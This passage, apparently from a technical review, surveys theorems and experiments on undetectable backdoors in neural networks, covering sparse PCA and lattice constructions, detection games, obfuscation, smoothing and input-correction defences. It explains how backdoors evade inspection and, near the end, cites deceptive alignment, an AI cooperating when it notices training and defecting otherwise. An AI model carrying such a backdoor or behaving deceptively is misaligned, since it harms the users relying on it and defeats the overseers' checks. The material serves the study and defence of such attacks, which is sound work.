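The theorem also limits what anyone can certify about robustness. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model err. Even if some training algorithm always produced classifiers without adversarial examples, an attacker could produce a classifier in which every input has one, and no efficient black-box test could distinguish it from a robust one.

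### The sparse PCA problem

The white-box theorems apply to far fewer models. They cover certain networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random. Training adjusts only how the network combines the hidden neurons' outputs.

In one version, each hidden neuron is a ReLU, which computes a weighted sum of the inputs and returns the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The honest algorithm draws each neuron's weight vector from N(0, I), so all the weights are independent standard normal variables. The backdoored network's weight vectors come from N(0, I + θvvᵀ), where v is a secret vector of length 1 with few non-zero entries. Their variance is 1 + θ along v and 1 in every perpendicular direction. An input shifted along v therefore produces unusually large responses, which can push the network's score over the decision threshold.

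The detector is given all the weight vectors and must determine which distribution they came from. Statisticians call this the sparse PCA detection problem, after principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which data vary most.

Suppose a layer has 10,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, θ is 1, and v has 100 non-zero entries of size 0.1. A detector given v could measure the variance of the 1,000 weight vectors along it. The variance would be about 2 for a backdoored network and 1 for one without a backdoor, with a random error of about 0.045, so the detector would almost never be wrong.

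Without v, the obvious tests fail. Ordinary principal component analysis finds the direction with the largest measured variance. With only 1,000 vectors in 10,000 dimensions, pure noise has a direction with a measured variance of about 17, so a variance of 2 does not stand out. Testing one input at a time also fails, because the variance of the affected weights rises only from 1 to 1.01, and this increase is far smaller than the random error. Testing every possible set of 100 inputs is infeasible because there are about 10^242 of them.

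Researchers believe the problem is hard because an efficient solution would also solve the planted clique problem. Among 10,000 people, where each pair has met with probability one half, the largest group in which everyone has met everyone else will probably have about 20 members. If someone secretly introduces 30 people to each other, they form a group too large to be a coincidence, but nobody knows an efficient way to detect it. Known efficient methods need a group on the order of the square root of the population, which is 100 here. The planted clique conjecture is that no efficient algorithm can detect much smaller groups. Decades of failed attempts to find one support the conjecture, but nobody has proved it, and a proof would also show that P is not equal to NP.

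The conjecture covers only spikes that are weak enough. One simple test adds up the squares of all the weights, because a spike makes this sum slightly larger on average. In the example above, this test is right about 54% of the time. If the layer had as many neurons as inputs and θ were still 1, the test would be right about 64% of the time however large the network became. To keep the test's advantage over guessing close to zero, θ must shrink as such a network grows. Goldwasser and colleagues, who present this version as an unoptimised sketch, require only that θ stay bounded, which is not quite enough. A weaker spike also needs a stronger trigger. Their proof uses triggers longer than 1/θ, while ordinary inputs have length 1.

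The main white-box theorem concerns a similar network with cosine functions in place of ReLUs, and it rests on a firmer assumption. Detecting this backdoor efficiently would require solving lattice problems that are believed to be hard even for quantum computers and that underlie much of post-quantum cryptography. If those problems are hard, any efficient detector's advantage is negligible in the strict sense, even if the detector also receives the training data and the random numbers that the attacker used. But the backdoor is easy to replicate, because the trigger is the same for every input. Anyone who sees one input with and without the trigger can subtract the two and recover the key.

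### Choosing a reference for trained networks

Practical networks also start from random weights, but training changes every layer in ways that depend on the data, the architecture and the details of the optimisation. Proving a backdoor undetectable in such a network therefore requires choosing a reference distribution.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) constructs a reference distribution by adding normally distributed noise to some of the weights in the final layers of a clean, pretrained image classifier. The resulting distribution is centred on the original classifier. The backdoored model contains the same kind of noise plus a component along a secret sparse direction. Even a detector with access to the original weights can only subtract them, and must then solve the sparse PCA problem.

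They conclude that no efficient test can separate backdoored models from noisy clean ones with an advantage that stays above a constant as the layers grow. This is weaker than what Goldwasser and colleagues' definition requires. The advantage tends to zero, but the planted clique conjecture gives no rate, so it might shrink very slowly.

The noisy models must also count as clean. Choudhary and colleagues assume that, on nearly all natural inputs, the original model's highest score exceeds the next one by some margin, and they keep the noise too small to overcome it. Their lemma shows that the noisy model gives the same answer as the original on inputs with a large enough margin. Triggered inputs need not have one, so the lemma does not establish the paper's claim that the models agree "on every input". In their experiments, the two models agreed on between 97.17% and 99.97% of the tested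 images. Triggers made for the backdoored model fooled the noisy model about as rarely as they fooled the original, which supports the claim for those triggers.

The same experiments show that the theorem guarantees little for networks of ordinary size. The table gives average clean accuracy over ten runs for three types of network and two image datasets.

| Network and dataset | Original | Noisy reference | Backdoored |
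|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 80.2% | 80.0% | 74.1% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 86.8% | 86.8% | 78.3% |
| Vision Transformer, CIFAR-10 | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.3% |
| ConvNet, SVHN | 91.1% | 90.9% | 85.2% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 94.3% | 94.3% | 85.2% |
| Vision Transformer, SVHN | 96.9% | 96.9% | 95.5% |

Measuring accuracy is an efficient test. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the accuracy of the noisy reference varied by only about 0.6 percentage points between runs, so a detector that flagged every model below 85% would catch most of the backdoored models and almost none of the clean ones. If the theorem's guarantee applied to models of this size, backdoored and clean models would have to be nearly equal in accuracy. They are much closer for the Vision Transformer. A detector in the distinguishing game can use the expected accuracy, which a real defender may not know.

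### Could a defender reject unusual weights?

Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that the noisy reference distribution of weights does not occur naturally. Ordinary training does not add calibrated noise to the final layers, so a proof that backdoored models look like noisy ones leaves open whether they look like the models people release.

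Choudhary and colleagues answer this in their paper. Whether a model has a backdoor depends only on how it responds to inputs. If a noisy model gives the same answers as a clean one, it is clean too, and any sound detector must pass it. Since no efficient test can distinguish the noisy models from the backdoored ones, an efficient detector that passes the noisy models must also pass most of the backdoored ones. This argument holds whether or not anyone would release a noisy model.

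The argument is valid for a detector that must never flag a clean model. But a defender may accept a cruder rule, such as refusing any model whose weights look unusual. This rule would reject some harmless models, which matters little if honest suppliers rarely produce models with such weights.

A defender who has the original weights can easily apply the rule by refusing any copy that differs from them, without finding out whether the alteration is a backdoor. Choudhary and colleagues' theorem doesn't exclude this, because it compares two distributions of altered models.

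Without the original, the defender has to judge whether the weights look like the product of ordinary training, and the theorem does not settle whether this is possible. The experiments by Choudhary and colleagues don't settle it either, because they measured how well existing detectors separate backdoored models from noisy ones and did not test whether the noise itself is detectable. A test for added noise would also produce false positives unless it could distinguish the noise from legitimate changes to the weights, such as rounding or fine-tuning.

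Eggen and colleagues' own attack uses no artificial noise. It strengthens a direction that the trained network already uses to separate two classes. Detecting the backdoor then requires distinguishing between two unknown distributions of trained weights, one with the strengthened direction and one without. Eggen and colleagues conjecture that no practical test can do this reliably. Trained weight matrices already have directions with unusually high variance, because that is how they represent features of the data, so a test for such directions would flag many clean models.

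This difficulty differs from the one in sparse PCA, where the detector is given the exact honest distribution but would need too much computing time to find v. Eggen and colleagues concede that their detector may be given the strength of the spike and can estimate its direction. However, it lacks the distribution of honest weights, as do the detectors that Pichler and colleagues study. More information could therefore make the test much easier, so Eggen and colleagues restrict their conjecture to defenders who have no clean version of the model and cannot train one.

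They also acknowledge that they have no principled range for the spike's strength. They say a proof would probably require a mathematical description of the weights of trained networks, which is an open problem.

### Statistical undetectability with a random first layer

Bogdanov and colleagues keep the random first layer, whose distribution is known, but allow many trained layers after it. Their theorem covers networks that satisfy three constraints.

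1. The first layer multiplies the input by an m-by-n matrix of independent standard normal numbers, which training never changes. Here n is the length of the input, and m is much smaller than n.
2. The remaining layers, taken together, neither stretch nor shrink the distance between two vectors by more than fixed factors.
3. Inputs are lists of whole numbers from a bounded range, such as pixel values.

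The attacker changes only how the random numbers in the first layer are generated. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the total variation distance between honest and backdoored networks is at most on the order of √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound applies to every test, even one with unlimited computing time.

The attacker's secret is a vector z, with entries +1 and −1, that the first layer maps almost to zero. A random matrix generated without a backdoor already has many such vectors, because there are 2^n candidates and only m outputs that have to be small. Building the matrix around a secret z only makes matrices with more of these vectors appear more often, in proportion to how many they have. Most of the proof shows that this number is nearly the same for almost all matrices when m is much smaller than n, so the distribution changes only slightly.

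For n = 10,000 inputs and m = 100, √(m/n) is 0.1. If we ignore constants and logarithms, no test is right more than 55% of the time. Halving √(m/n) takes four times as many inputs for the same m.

Bogdanov and colleagues also show that the bound is nearly tight. The sum of the squared first-layer weights is on average smaller by about m in a backdoored network, because the weights have almost no component along z. In the example, the sum is about 100 below its usual value of 1,000,000, but it varies randomly by about 1,400, so a test based on it is right about 51% of the time. An advantage of order √(m/n) is not negligible, so this backdoor is detectable by the strict cryptographic standard. The advantage also grows with the number of models tested. If a supplier delivered 1,000 such models, either all honest or all backdoored with separately drawn first layers, the same test applied to all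 of them together would be right about 87% of the time.

The second constraint excludes most ordinary classifiers. A classifier usually reduces hundreds of internal values to a handful of scores, and a layer that does this must map some very different vectors to the same result. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore demonstrated the backdoor on an embedding model, which turns each image into a list of numbers so that similar images have similar lists. They used 784-pixel pictures of clothing and a first layer with m = 256. This makes √(m/n) about 0.57, so the theorem guarantees little. If z maps almost exactly to zero, the sum-of-squares test would be right about 58% of the time. Bogdanov and colleagues leave the precise distance for such networks to future work.

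Their backdoor also differs from the one in the stop-sign experiment. Adding z to an input hardly changes the output, because the first layer nearly erases z. The attacker can thus find two distant inputs that the model treats as almost the same, which could cause false matches in a system that compares images. But a stop sign with z added still gets nearly the same output as before, so the attacker can't use z to make the model classify it as a speed-limit sign.

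### How much power the secret adds

A backdoor matters only if the secret lets its owner do something that others can't. Bogdanov and colleagues measure this with the backdoor strength, which for their type of backdoor is

(smallest output distance that an efficient algorithm can achieve without the secret) / (largest output distance between x and x + z).

If the strength is above 1, the owner of the secret can produce pairs of inputs with more similar outputs than anyone else can. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions about lattice problems, it is at least of the order of

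2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β),

where β is the ratio between the most and the least that the later layers can stretch a distance. For n = 10,000 and m = 100, this is about 10^27/β. For the clothing model it is only about 0.02/β, and since β is at least 1, the theorem does not show that the secret gives any advantage at that size.

The backdoor is undetectable even to someone with unlimited computing time, but its strength depends on computing time being limited. Without that limit, someone could try every possible vector and find one as good as z.

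In small experiments with a single layer and n = 100, the secret vector produced an output more than a hundred million times closer to zero than the best vector that three other algorithms found. The theorem guarantees a much smaller gap, but a secret vector whose output is this close to zero makes the honest and backdoored matrices statistically distinguishable. Bogdanov and colleagues think that efficient tests might still fail to tell them apart, but they have not proved it.

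Goldwasser and colleagues did not analyse whether someone without the key could find adversarial examples as good as those the key provides. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, who credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with the observation, the strength of the 2022 cosine construction is below 1, meaning that an efficient attacker without the key can find better ones. This is hard to reconcile with Goldwasser and colleagues' statement that their triggers are far smaller than naturally occurring adversarial perturbations. If Bogdanov and colleagues are right, the undetectability theorem still holds, but an attacker does not need the key.

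A short calculation suggests that the ReLU version has a similar weakness. With many neurons, an honest network's score is close to the length of the input divided by √(2π), so anyone can raise it by making the input longer. For an input of length 1 and θ = 1, a trigger of length 2 along v raises the score to 3/√(2π). Someone without the key can get the same score from an honest network by adding a perpendicular vector of length 2.83, so the key makes the trigger only about 30% shorter.

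Eggen and colleagues showed the same triggered images to clean and backdoored models, which allows a direct comparison. On CIFAR-10, a clean Vision Transformer already mistook 91% of triggered cars for trucks, and the backdoor raised this to 95%. The backdoor made a much greater difference on images of blood cells. The clean model never mistook triggered cells of one type for the target type, while the backdoored model did so 89% of the time.

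Detecting a backdoor matters less when its strength is low, because strangers could fool even a clean model almost as easily as a backdoored one, as with the normally trained models in which Tao and colleagues found natural backdoors. With the signature-based backdoor, by contrast, only the holder of the key can fool the backdoored classifier if the original has no adversarial examples.

### What obfuscation buys and costs

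In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) use indistinguishability obfuscation to prove a much more general white-box theorem. This cryptographic method rewrites a program so that no efficient test can tell which of two equally large programs with identical behaviour it came from. The theorem covers networks from any training algorithm, and the backdoor is non-replicable as well as undetectable. However, the theorem compares obfuscated backdoored models with obfuscated clean ones, so the honest supplier must obfuscate its models too. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider them far from practical. A defender could refuse obfuscated models, which would exclude hardly any honest suppliers today because the method is too inefficient for real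 networks.

### What a defender can still control

The white-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues and of Bogdanov and colleagues require control over the random numbers used in training. A client who pays a provider to train a model can take this control away, and Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways. The client can supply the random numbers, the provider can prove that it drew them correctly, or several servers can generate them jointly with a protocol that works as long as at least one server is honest.

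The first method takes little compute for networks with a fixed random first layer. The client chooses the starting value of a random number generator, generates the layer and compares it with the one in the delivered model. Any difference shows that the provider did not follow the agreement. The comparison covers only that layer, so the provider could still have tampered with the rest of the network.

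To let the client check the rest, the provider can use verified computation to prove that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. Producing this proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The proof must also cover the random numbers, because otherwise a provider could run the honest algorithm with tampered random numbers and still pass. The client must also specify the algorithm and the data in advance, which Goldwasser and colleagues point out is much harder when the client is also paying for the provider's expertise. If the agreed data contain poisoned examples, the proof will only confirm that the provider trained on them correctly.

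Someone who downloads a model has no say in how its supplier trained it. If the original developer has published the weights or a cryptographic checksum of them, the user can at least confirm that nobody has changed them since. Otherwise the user can examine suspicious inputs as they arrive, or try to weaken any backdoor without first establishing that one exists. The theorems about undetectable weights do not rule out either approach.

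## Checking one input at a time

A defender who checks each input as it arrives has to judge only that input, whereas inspecting the model in advance means considering every input that might activate a backdoor. If the input contains a trigger, the defender also has a working example of an input that activates the backdoor, which the detectors in the theorems about undetectable weights never receive.

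*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that deciding whether a ReLU network has a trigger like the yellow square, a patch of fixed pixels that forces one label whatever the rest of the image contains, is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. This means that it is as hard as any problem of the form "is there an x such that, for every y, some easily checked condition holds?" Here x is the patch and y is the rest of the image. Researchers believe such problems are harder in the worst case than NP-complete ones. A defender who already has a suspicious image does not need to search for the patch, but still has to work out whether the model's answer to that image is wrong.

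### The random-trigger game

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) formulate input detection as a game. Every function in the game takes n bits, returns 0 or 1, and belongs to a class F that both players know, such as all networks with a certain architecture.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, picks a distribution D of inputs and a clean function f from F.
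2. Chance draws an input x* from D. This input is the trigger.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A fair coin toss determines what the defender receives, which is either f with a fresh random input from D, or f* with x*. The defender must decide which.

The defender sees the function's complete description and can draw more inputs from D, but it can label them only with the function it received, so it has no correct labels for comparison. If the attacker breaks the rules in step 3, the defender wins whenever it receives f*.

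The trigger in this game is a whole input drawn from the clean distribution, so the defender can't succeed by looking for something odd in the input, such as a yellow square on a stop sign. Any evidence must be in how the function processes the input.

In practice a backdoored model receives mostly clean inputs, and the game leaves out this case. A good method still rarely flags those inputs, because the attacker may pick any function in F as the clean one, including a backdoored function. If a method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, it flags at most a fraction 2δ of random inputs to any fixed function in F.

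### Why the trigger must be random

Christiano and colleagues use a simple class of functions to show why the trigger must be drawn at random, and only after the attacker has fixed f. Each function returns 1 on a single special input and 0 on all others. Suppose inputs have 10 bits, so there are 1,024 of them, and D is uniform.

In the correct order, the attacker fixes a function with special input a, and then x* arrives. Unless x* equals a, f returns 0 on x*, so f* must return 1 there. The only function in the class that does this is the one with special input x*. A defender who flags an input whenever the function returns 1 is right 1,023 times out of 1,024.

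Now suppose the attacker sees x* before choosing f. The attacker can use the function with special input x* as the clean function f, and a function with another random special input as f*. The two functions differ on only two inputs, and the backdoor removes the special case at x* instead of adding one there. Whichever way the coin lands, the defender receives a function with a random special input, along with a second random input on which the function almost always returns 0. After a small adjustment for coincidences, the two cases have exactly the same distribution, so no method is right more than half the time.

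An attacker who can choose the trigger doesn't need to see it in advance. The attacker can first fix a function that treats one random input, a, as a special case, then choose a as the trigger and move the special case to another input.

### VC dimension and the best possible confidence

How well the defender can do depends on the VC dimension of F, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The class above has VC dimension 1, because no function in it returns 1 on two different inputs. Straight lines in a plane have VC dimension 3, because a line can separate the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but no set of four points can be separated in all sixteen. A lookup table with 1,000 freely chosen entries has VC dimension 1,000.

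If the defender has unlimited computing time, the highest confidence it can guarantee is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". Write d for the VC dimension. The full proof shows that the best method fails with probability at most 15dε and at least ½(d − 1)ε, as long as these figures are below 1/2.

The lower bound on failure comes from an attack on a class that behaves like a lookup table on d inputs. The attacker gives d − 1 of the inputs probability ε each, chooses their labels by independent coin tosses, and puts the remaining probability on the last input. To insert the backdoor, the attacker flips only the label of x*. Because the labels were random, the defender can't infer the original label of x* from the labels of the other inputs. The defender can do better than guessing only when it receives the last input.

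### Relearning the function and taking a vote

The defence used to prove the upper bound tries to predict what the clean function would output. The defender draws a small sample from D, labels it with the suspect function, and uses a learning algorithm to predict the label of the suspicious input from the sample alone. The defender repeats this many times with new samples and flags the input if most of the predictions differ from the suspect function's output. Christiano and colleagues adapted this method from work by Hanneke and colleagues on poisoned training data.

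A larger sample makes the predictions more accurate, but it is also more likely to contain an input on which f* differs from f, in which case the algorithm might learn the backdoor.

Suppose d = 100 and ε = 10⁻⁵. The proof sets the sample size at about 1/(5ε), or 20,000. A prediction method by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth then errs on at most about d/20,000, or 0.5%, of random inputs. Some inputs are harder to predict than others, so the votes on a given input can be wrong together. But whenever the majority is wrong, at least half the votes are wrong. If this happened on more than 1% of inputs, the average error would exceed 0.5%, so the false positive rate is at most 1%.

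If the defender has received f* and x*, up to 20% of the samples may contain an input on which the two functions differ. These bad samples occur independently, so the chance that they affect at least a quarter of 2,000 votes is at most about 0.005%. Ordinary prediction errors affect another quarter of the votes on at most 2% of triggers. The missed detection rate is therefore at most about 2%, and the overall probability of failure is about 1.5%. No method can guarantee a failure probability below about 0.05%.

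An error rate of 1.5% may still be too high in practice, because almost all inputs are clean. A service that receives a million inputs a day could have up to 10,000 false alarms a day.

Christiano and colleagues also analyse a defender who picks a random function from F, with a probability that falls exponentially as the function's disagreement with the suspect one grows. This works almost as well as relearning, losing only a logarithmic factor. Both methods replace the suspect function with a similar but more typical one. When ε is far below 1/d, any backdoored function must be unusual for its class, and a typical replacement is unlikely to give the same answer on x*.

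### The demands of a large network

The VC dimension of a large neural network is at least on the order of its number of weights, so we take d = 10⁹ for a network with a billion weights. Keeping the bound on failure at 1.5% then requires ε to be at most 10⁻¹², and each of the 2,000 votes needs 200 billion examples. If ε is as large as 10⁻⁹, some attacker can make every method no better than guessing. The guarantee therefore does not cover a backdoor that is active on one clean input in a billion, even though an ordinary test set would almost never reveal it.

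These figures assume the worst possible data and the worst possible clean function. Real networks often learn well from far fewer examples than they have weights, and the argument works for any learner that predicts f accurately from about 1/(5ε) examples. If networks trained on a million of the suspect model's answers would mispredict a clean model on 1% of inputs, the same reasoning gives a failure probability of about 3% for any ε up to 2 × 10⁻⁷. The defender would still have to train at least a thousand networks.

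### Defence in polynomial time

The prediction method in the proof takes exponential time, so the theorem doesn't show that a practical defence exists. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time method can reach any confidence below 1 when ε is small enough. Small enough here means less than 1/p, where p is some polynomial in the input length and the inverse of the permitted failure probability.

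They compare this with efficient PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnability. A class is efficiently PAC learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can use random labelled examples to find, with high probability, a function that is right on nearly all inputs, whatever distribution the inputs come from. Every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable, because the defender can use the efficient learner in the voting method. For instance, 600 votes are enough to keep the failure probability below 5% if the learner's error is at most 0.83%.

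A class can be defendable without being learnable. Consider 2ⁿ functions whose values are set by independent coin tosses. No algorithm can learn one of them from a reasonable number of examples. But any two of them almost certainly differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find a valid f*, and the defender can accept every input. The example becomes less trivial if each function may also have one exceptional input, which its description lists. The attacker then has valid backdoors, but the defender can check the description to see whether the suspicious input is the exception.

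These functions need a shared source of random values that is too large to store. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that a class of functions that computers can evaluate efficiently would also work, assuming that one-way functions exist. They also ask whether logarithmic-depth Boolean circuits of polynomial size are efficiently defendable. Such circuits are not efficiently learnable if computing discrete cube roots is hard. As of December 2026, no published work appears to have settled the conjecture or the question.

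### Circuits that defeat an efficient defender

Polynomial-size Boolean circuits of unrestricted depth are not efficiently defendable if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. In the proof, the clean function f is an obfuscated program for a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its key. The proof also uses a punctured key, which computes the function correctly everywhere except at x* and reveals nothing about the correct output there.

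The backdoored program f* contains the punctured key and a stored wrong answer for x*. The proof compares f* with f through a third program, which contains the punctured key and the right answer for x*. The third program behaves exactly like f, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. It is also indistinguishable from f*, because anyone who could tell the right answer from the wrong one would have learned something that the punctured key hides. An efficient defender therefore does hardly better than guessing, even with the complete program and the trigger.

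A defender with unlimited computing time could use the voting method and almost always succeed. For example, a class of circuits with million-bit descriptions has a VC dimension of at most a million. If inputs have 128 bits, ε is 2⁻¹²⁸, and the method fails with probability below 10⁻³¹. A defender with the original key would need little computing time, since it could calculate the right answer for x* and compare that with the circuit's output.

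Large neural networks can compute anything that such circuits can, so no efficient method can defend every large network. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this particular construction. They consider it more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in a looser sense, since networks are so hard to reverse-engineer.

### Checking the depth of a decision tree

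A decision tree tests one input bit at a time and branches on its value until it reaches a leaf, which contains the output. If inputs are uniformly distributed, the defender can check a suspicious input without any learning, by following it through the tree and flagging it if the leaf is unusually deep, meaning that the path tests many different bits.

The method works because each node in the tree sends half of the inputs that reach it down each branch, so a leaf at depth k receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of all inputs. If the tree has at most s leaves, then the leaves that each receive at most a fraction δ/s of the inputs together receive at most a fraction δ. A defender who flags only the inputs that reach those leaves therefore has a false positive rate of at most δ.

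It also catches triggers. The trees f and f* give different answers on every input that reaches the same leaf as x* in both trees. Membership in this group depends on at most depth(f) + depth(f*) input bits, where each depth is that of the leaf x* reaches. The group therefore makes up at least 2^−(depth(f) + depth(f*)) of all inputs, and the rules limit this share to ε. Since x* is random, its leaf in f is probably shallow, in which case its leaf in f* must be deep.

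For a tree with 1,000 leaves and δ = 0.01, the defender flags inputs that reach depth 17 or more. The guarantee requires ε to be below 10⁻¹⁰, so the depths of the leaves that x* reaches in f and f* must add up to at least 34. If x* reaches depth 10 in f, it reaches depth 24 or more in f*, well beyond the threshold of 17. The check takes about as long as evaluating the tree once and uses no further examples.

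This argument depends on the inputs being uniform. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are often nearly identical, and a tree might test 20 such pixels in a row. If all 20 were always equal, half of the images could reach a leaf at depth 20, and the defender would flag them all. The defender could instead estimate each leaf's share of inputs from a sample, but the second half of the argument would still fail, because two common leaves can share almost no inputs when bits are correlated.

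Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic, because it examines how the function computes its answer to one input. They hope similar defences exist for other classes, but an example by Thomas Read shows that a simple version fails for Boolean formulas. The clean formula takes n bits and returns 1 if the last two are both 1. The backdoored formula also returns 1 if all bits except the last are 1, so the two differ on a single input. Written in the obvious way, the backdoored formula has a part that is active on only one input in 2ⁿ⁻¹, which a defender could notice. But Read found an equivalent formula in which every gate receives every combination of values at least one eighth of the time, so a defender would have to rewrite the formula before looking for rare activity.

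### When the attacker chooses the trigger

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a tax authority that buys a model to select returns for auditing. The supplier might secretly add a list of favoured people whose returns always pass. If these people are typical taxpayers and the supplier has to take their returns as they are, it is reasonable to assume the trigger is random. The supplier might instead sell a small change to the address, such as "E 64th St." for "East 64th Street", that makes any return pass. In that case the supplier designs the trigger, as the attacker did with the yellow square.

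The voting method can fail against such an attacker even if its predictions are accurate on average. In the example with d = 100, the votes may be wrong about the clean function on up to 1% of inputs. A random trigger is rarely one of these inputs, but an attacker who can identify them can always choose one as the trigger. The votes will then match the backdoored answer, and the defender will accept it.

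If the trigger lies outside the clean distribution, the theorem gives no guarantee. For example, the word "quokka", which triggers the spam filter's backdoor, never occurs in clean e-mails. A filter retrained on clean e-mails by the same method would give the word no weight, so the vote might well expose the backdoor. But the vote would also flag a harmless filter that had learned from old zoo newsletters that the word indicates genuine mail, and the clean distribution doesn't determine which filter is right about the word.

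The game doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem of Pichler and colleagues. Although the game allows any data distribution, it limits the class of functions, requires the trigger to be a random clean input and lets the defender draw more inputs from exactly that distribution.

Other restrictions on the attacker can make defence possible. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) proves that a defence exists for every task with bounded VC dimension in a model where the attacker chooses the inputs but has less control in other respects. A defender could also screen inputs with a trigger rule reconstructed from labelled examples. According to *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, this takes on the order of v/e examples, ignoring a logarithmic factor, where v is the VC dimension of the possible rules and e is the permitted error. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the number rises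 by a factor of about 1.6.

Christiano and colleagues were motivated by deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves cooperatively when it notices signs of training and uncooperatively otherwise. In their analogy, f is a fully cooperative model, f* is a deceptive one and x* is an input on which the deceptive model stops cooperating. They acknowledge that x* need not be random in that case. They also find defences based on relearning unsatisfying, because a similar learning process would have produced the deception.

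### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can also try to make a backdoor harmless without deciding whether one exists. The computer scientist Or Zamir compares this to hand-washing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) prove that continuing to train a model on trusted data can leave a backdoor fully intact. They show how to convert any network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that computes the same function but does not change under gradient descent, whatever the training objective. The new network has enough redundancy that a small change to any single weight does not affect the output, so the gradient is always zero. A user who watched the weights would notice that training did not change them. The result doesn't show that their backdoors in networks with random first-layer weights would survive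 further training.

The same paper analyses smoothing, which replaces the model's answer to an input with its average answer to many noisy copies. Suppose that the model h returns a number between −1 and 1, and that the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ in each of n coordinates. For any model, however malicious, the smoothed version g satisfies

|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · ‖x − y‖,

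where e is about 2.718. A trigger that is short compared with σ can therefore change the answer only slightly. The average can also be cheap to estimate, since about 1,100 noisy copies give it to within 0.1 with 99% probability, whatever the number of coordinates.

To guarantee that g is also accurate, Goldwasser and colleagues assume that clean inputs are uniformly distributed over some region and that the correct output changes by at most L per unit of distance. Smoothing then adds at most 2Lσ√n to the average error.

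For large triggers the two guarantees are hard to combine. For images with 10,000 pixels, each with a value between 0 and 1, and a trigger of length 2, limiting the trigger's effect to 0.25 requires σ to be about 31, which would make the picture unrecognisable. With that much noise, keeping the added error below 0.1 would require L to be at most 0.000016. Since no two such images are more than 100 apart, the correct output could then vary by at most 0.0016 over all possible images. For small triggers, the user can choose a much smaller σ and measure the smoothed model's accuracy directly, because the limit on the trigger's effect holds without any assumption about the data.

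An attacker who knows σ can use a larger trigger. Smoothing also fails if the attacker wants a wrong answer for one particular input, such as a favoured person's tax return. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that the attacker can make the model give the wrong answer throughout the region around that input. The average over that region is then wrong too, but the region may be so small that the model's overall accuracy hardly changes.

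### Correcting answers from distant inputs

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues avoid this problem by querying the model at points that depend on the suspicious input but each look like a random clean input. An accurate model must be right on most such points. In their setting the attacker chooses the model and the suspicious input but not the data, whereas in the random-trigger game the attacker chooses the data and the input is drawn at random.

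Their simplest method assumes that the correct output is close to a linear function and that clean inputs are uniformly distributed over a bounded convex region. Given a suspicious input x*, the defender picks two random points on a straight line with x*, runs the model on both, and extends the line through those outputs to estimate the correct output at x*. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median of the estimates, without using the model's own output at x*.

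The defender has to choose the two points carefully. Suppose the region is a 100-dimensional ball centred on x*. If the defender picked points evenly along a radius, half of them would lie less than halfway to the edge. But that inner ball contains only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of clean inputs, so an attacker could corrupt all of it without measurably reducing the model's accuracy. The method therefore picks points farther out more often, so that each one, taken alone, is uniformly distributed over the ball.

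Small errors in the model's answers at distant points grow when the defender extends the line to x*. With n coordinates, the guarantee holds only if the model's typical error is 20n times smaller than the error the defender will accept. If the noise in the correct labels is harmless and the defender has labelled examples, a refined method reduces the growth from order n to about n^0.9 and prevents the attacker from pushing the average answer in either direction.

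For polynomials of degree k, the defender fits a curve through the answers at k + 1 points on a line. For Fourier-heavy functions, it reconstructs a whole clean model. Any function of n bits is a weighted sum of parities, each of which depends only on whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The function is Fourier-heavy if every nonzero weight has at least a certain size. This class includes shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few of the bits. A backdoor that changes few answers can change each weight only slightly, so the same parities have large weights in every sufficiently accurate model. The defender finds these parities by querying the suspect model, then uses its own labelled examples to estimate their weights.

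The table lists the main assumptions and the accuracy the proofs require in some small cases. In the first two rows, the defender wants the corrected answer to be within 1 unit.

| Correct labels are close to | Clean inputs | Labelled examples | Accuracy required of the suspect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A linear function of 100 numbers | Uniform over a bounded convex region | None | Within 1/2,000 on most inputs |
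| A polynomial of degree 2 in 100 numbers | Uniform over a bounded convex region | None | Within about 1 part in 4 billion on most inputs |
| A Fourier-heavy function of 64 bits, with parities of at most 6 bits | Uniform over all 64-bit strings | Some | Wrong on at most 7 inputs in a million |

The defender can check accuracy on labelled data before relying on the method, but confirming an error rate of 7 in a million would take several hundred thousand examples. Photographs and tax returns are also far from uniformly distributed. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and leave open whether similar methods exist for functions common in real data.

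The guarantee is that the answer at x* will be almost the same whichever sufficiently accurate model the attacker supplies. The answer may still be wrong, but the attacker can't choose when it is wrong.

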